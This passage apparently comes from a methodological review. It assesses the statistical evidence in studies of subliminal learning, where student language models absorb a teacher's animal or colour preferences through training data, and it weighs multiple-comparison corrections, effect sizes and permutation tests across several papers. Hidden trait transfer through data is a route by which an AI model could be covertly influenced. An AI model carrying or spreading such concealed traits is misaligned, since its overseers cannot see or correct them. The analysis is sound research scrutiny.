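Chance alone would produce about 2.3 significant results in each direction before correction, so at least some of the 22 must be real. Two other combinations moved significantly in the opposite direction before correction, about as many as chance predicts, and neither was significant after it. The three animals that fell in Van der Weijden and colleagues' study need the same check.

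Kim and Choi include the Benjamini–Yekutieli version because many of the combinations share a student model, test questions and seed numbers. With 46 tests, it amounts to running Benjamini–Hochberg at about 2.3% instead of 10%. All 18 results they count as established come from at least 16 pairs of students.

Two of their results show why effect size alone isn't enough. In one setting, the average transfer was 0.026 for otters against beavers and 0.027 for elephants against tigers. The effect had the expected sign in 15 of 16 pairs of students for otters and beavers (p < 0.001), but in only 10 of 20 for elephants and tigers (p = 0.248). A single pair of students for each comparison could not have shown this difference.

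The effects that survive are also small. They are changes in the probabilities of animal names. Kim and Choi tested in twelve combinations whether the students' sampled answers had changed too, and found no significant change after Benjamini–Hochberg correction (the lowest adjusted p-value was 0.28).

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* applies the Holm correction to the tests behind its claim that related traits gain together. It randomly reassigns the traits to groups of the same sizes and checks how often the random groups show as much clustering as the real ones. The clustering is significant for all 30 combinations of model, training data and trait type, with adjusted p-values below 0.013. This is strong evidence of clustering, but it doesn't show that a preference for any particular animal passed from teacher to student. The paper gives no p-values for its 100 students of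 teachers with two favorite colors, because the students share a control and the same colors appear in many pairs.

Tang and colleagues also test broad claims by comparing ten kinds of teacher–student pair, such as models with different initial weights or different architectures. Each comparison reaches 0.00005, the lowest p-value that their shuffling allows. All ten would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by ten to give 0.0005.
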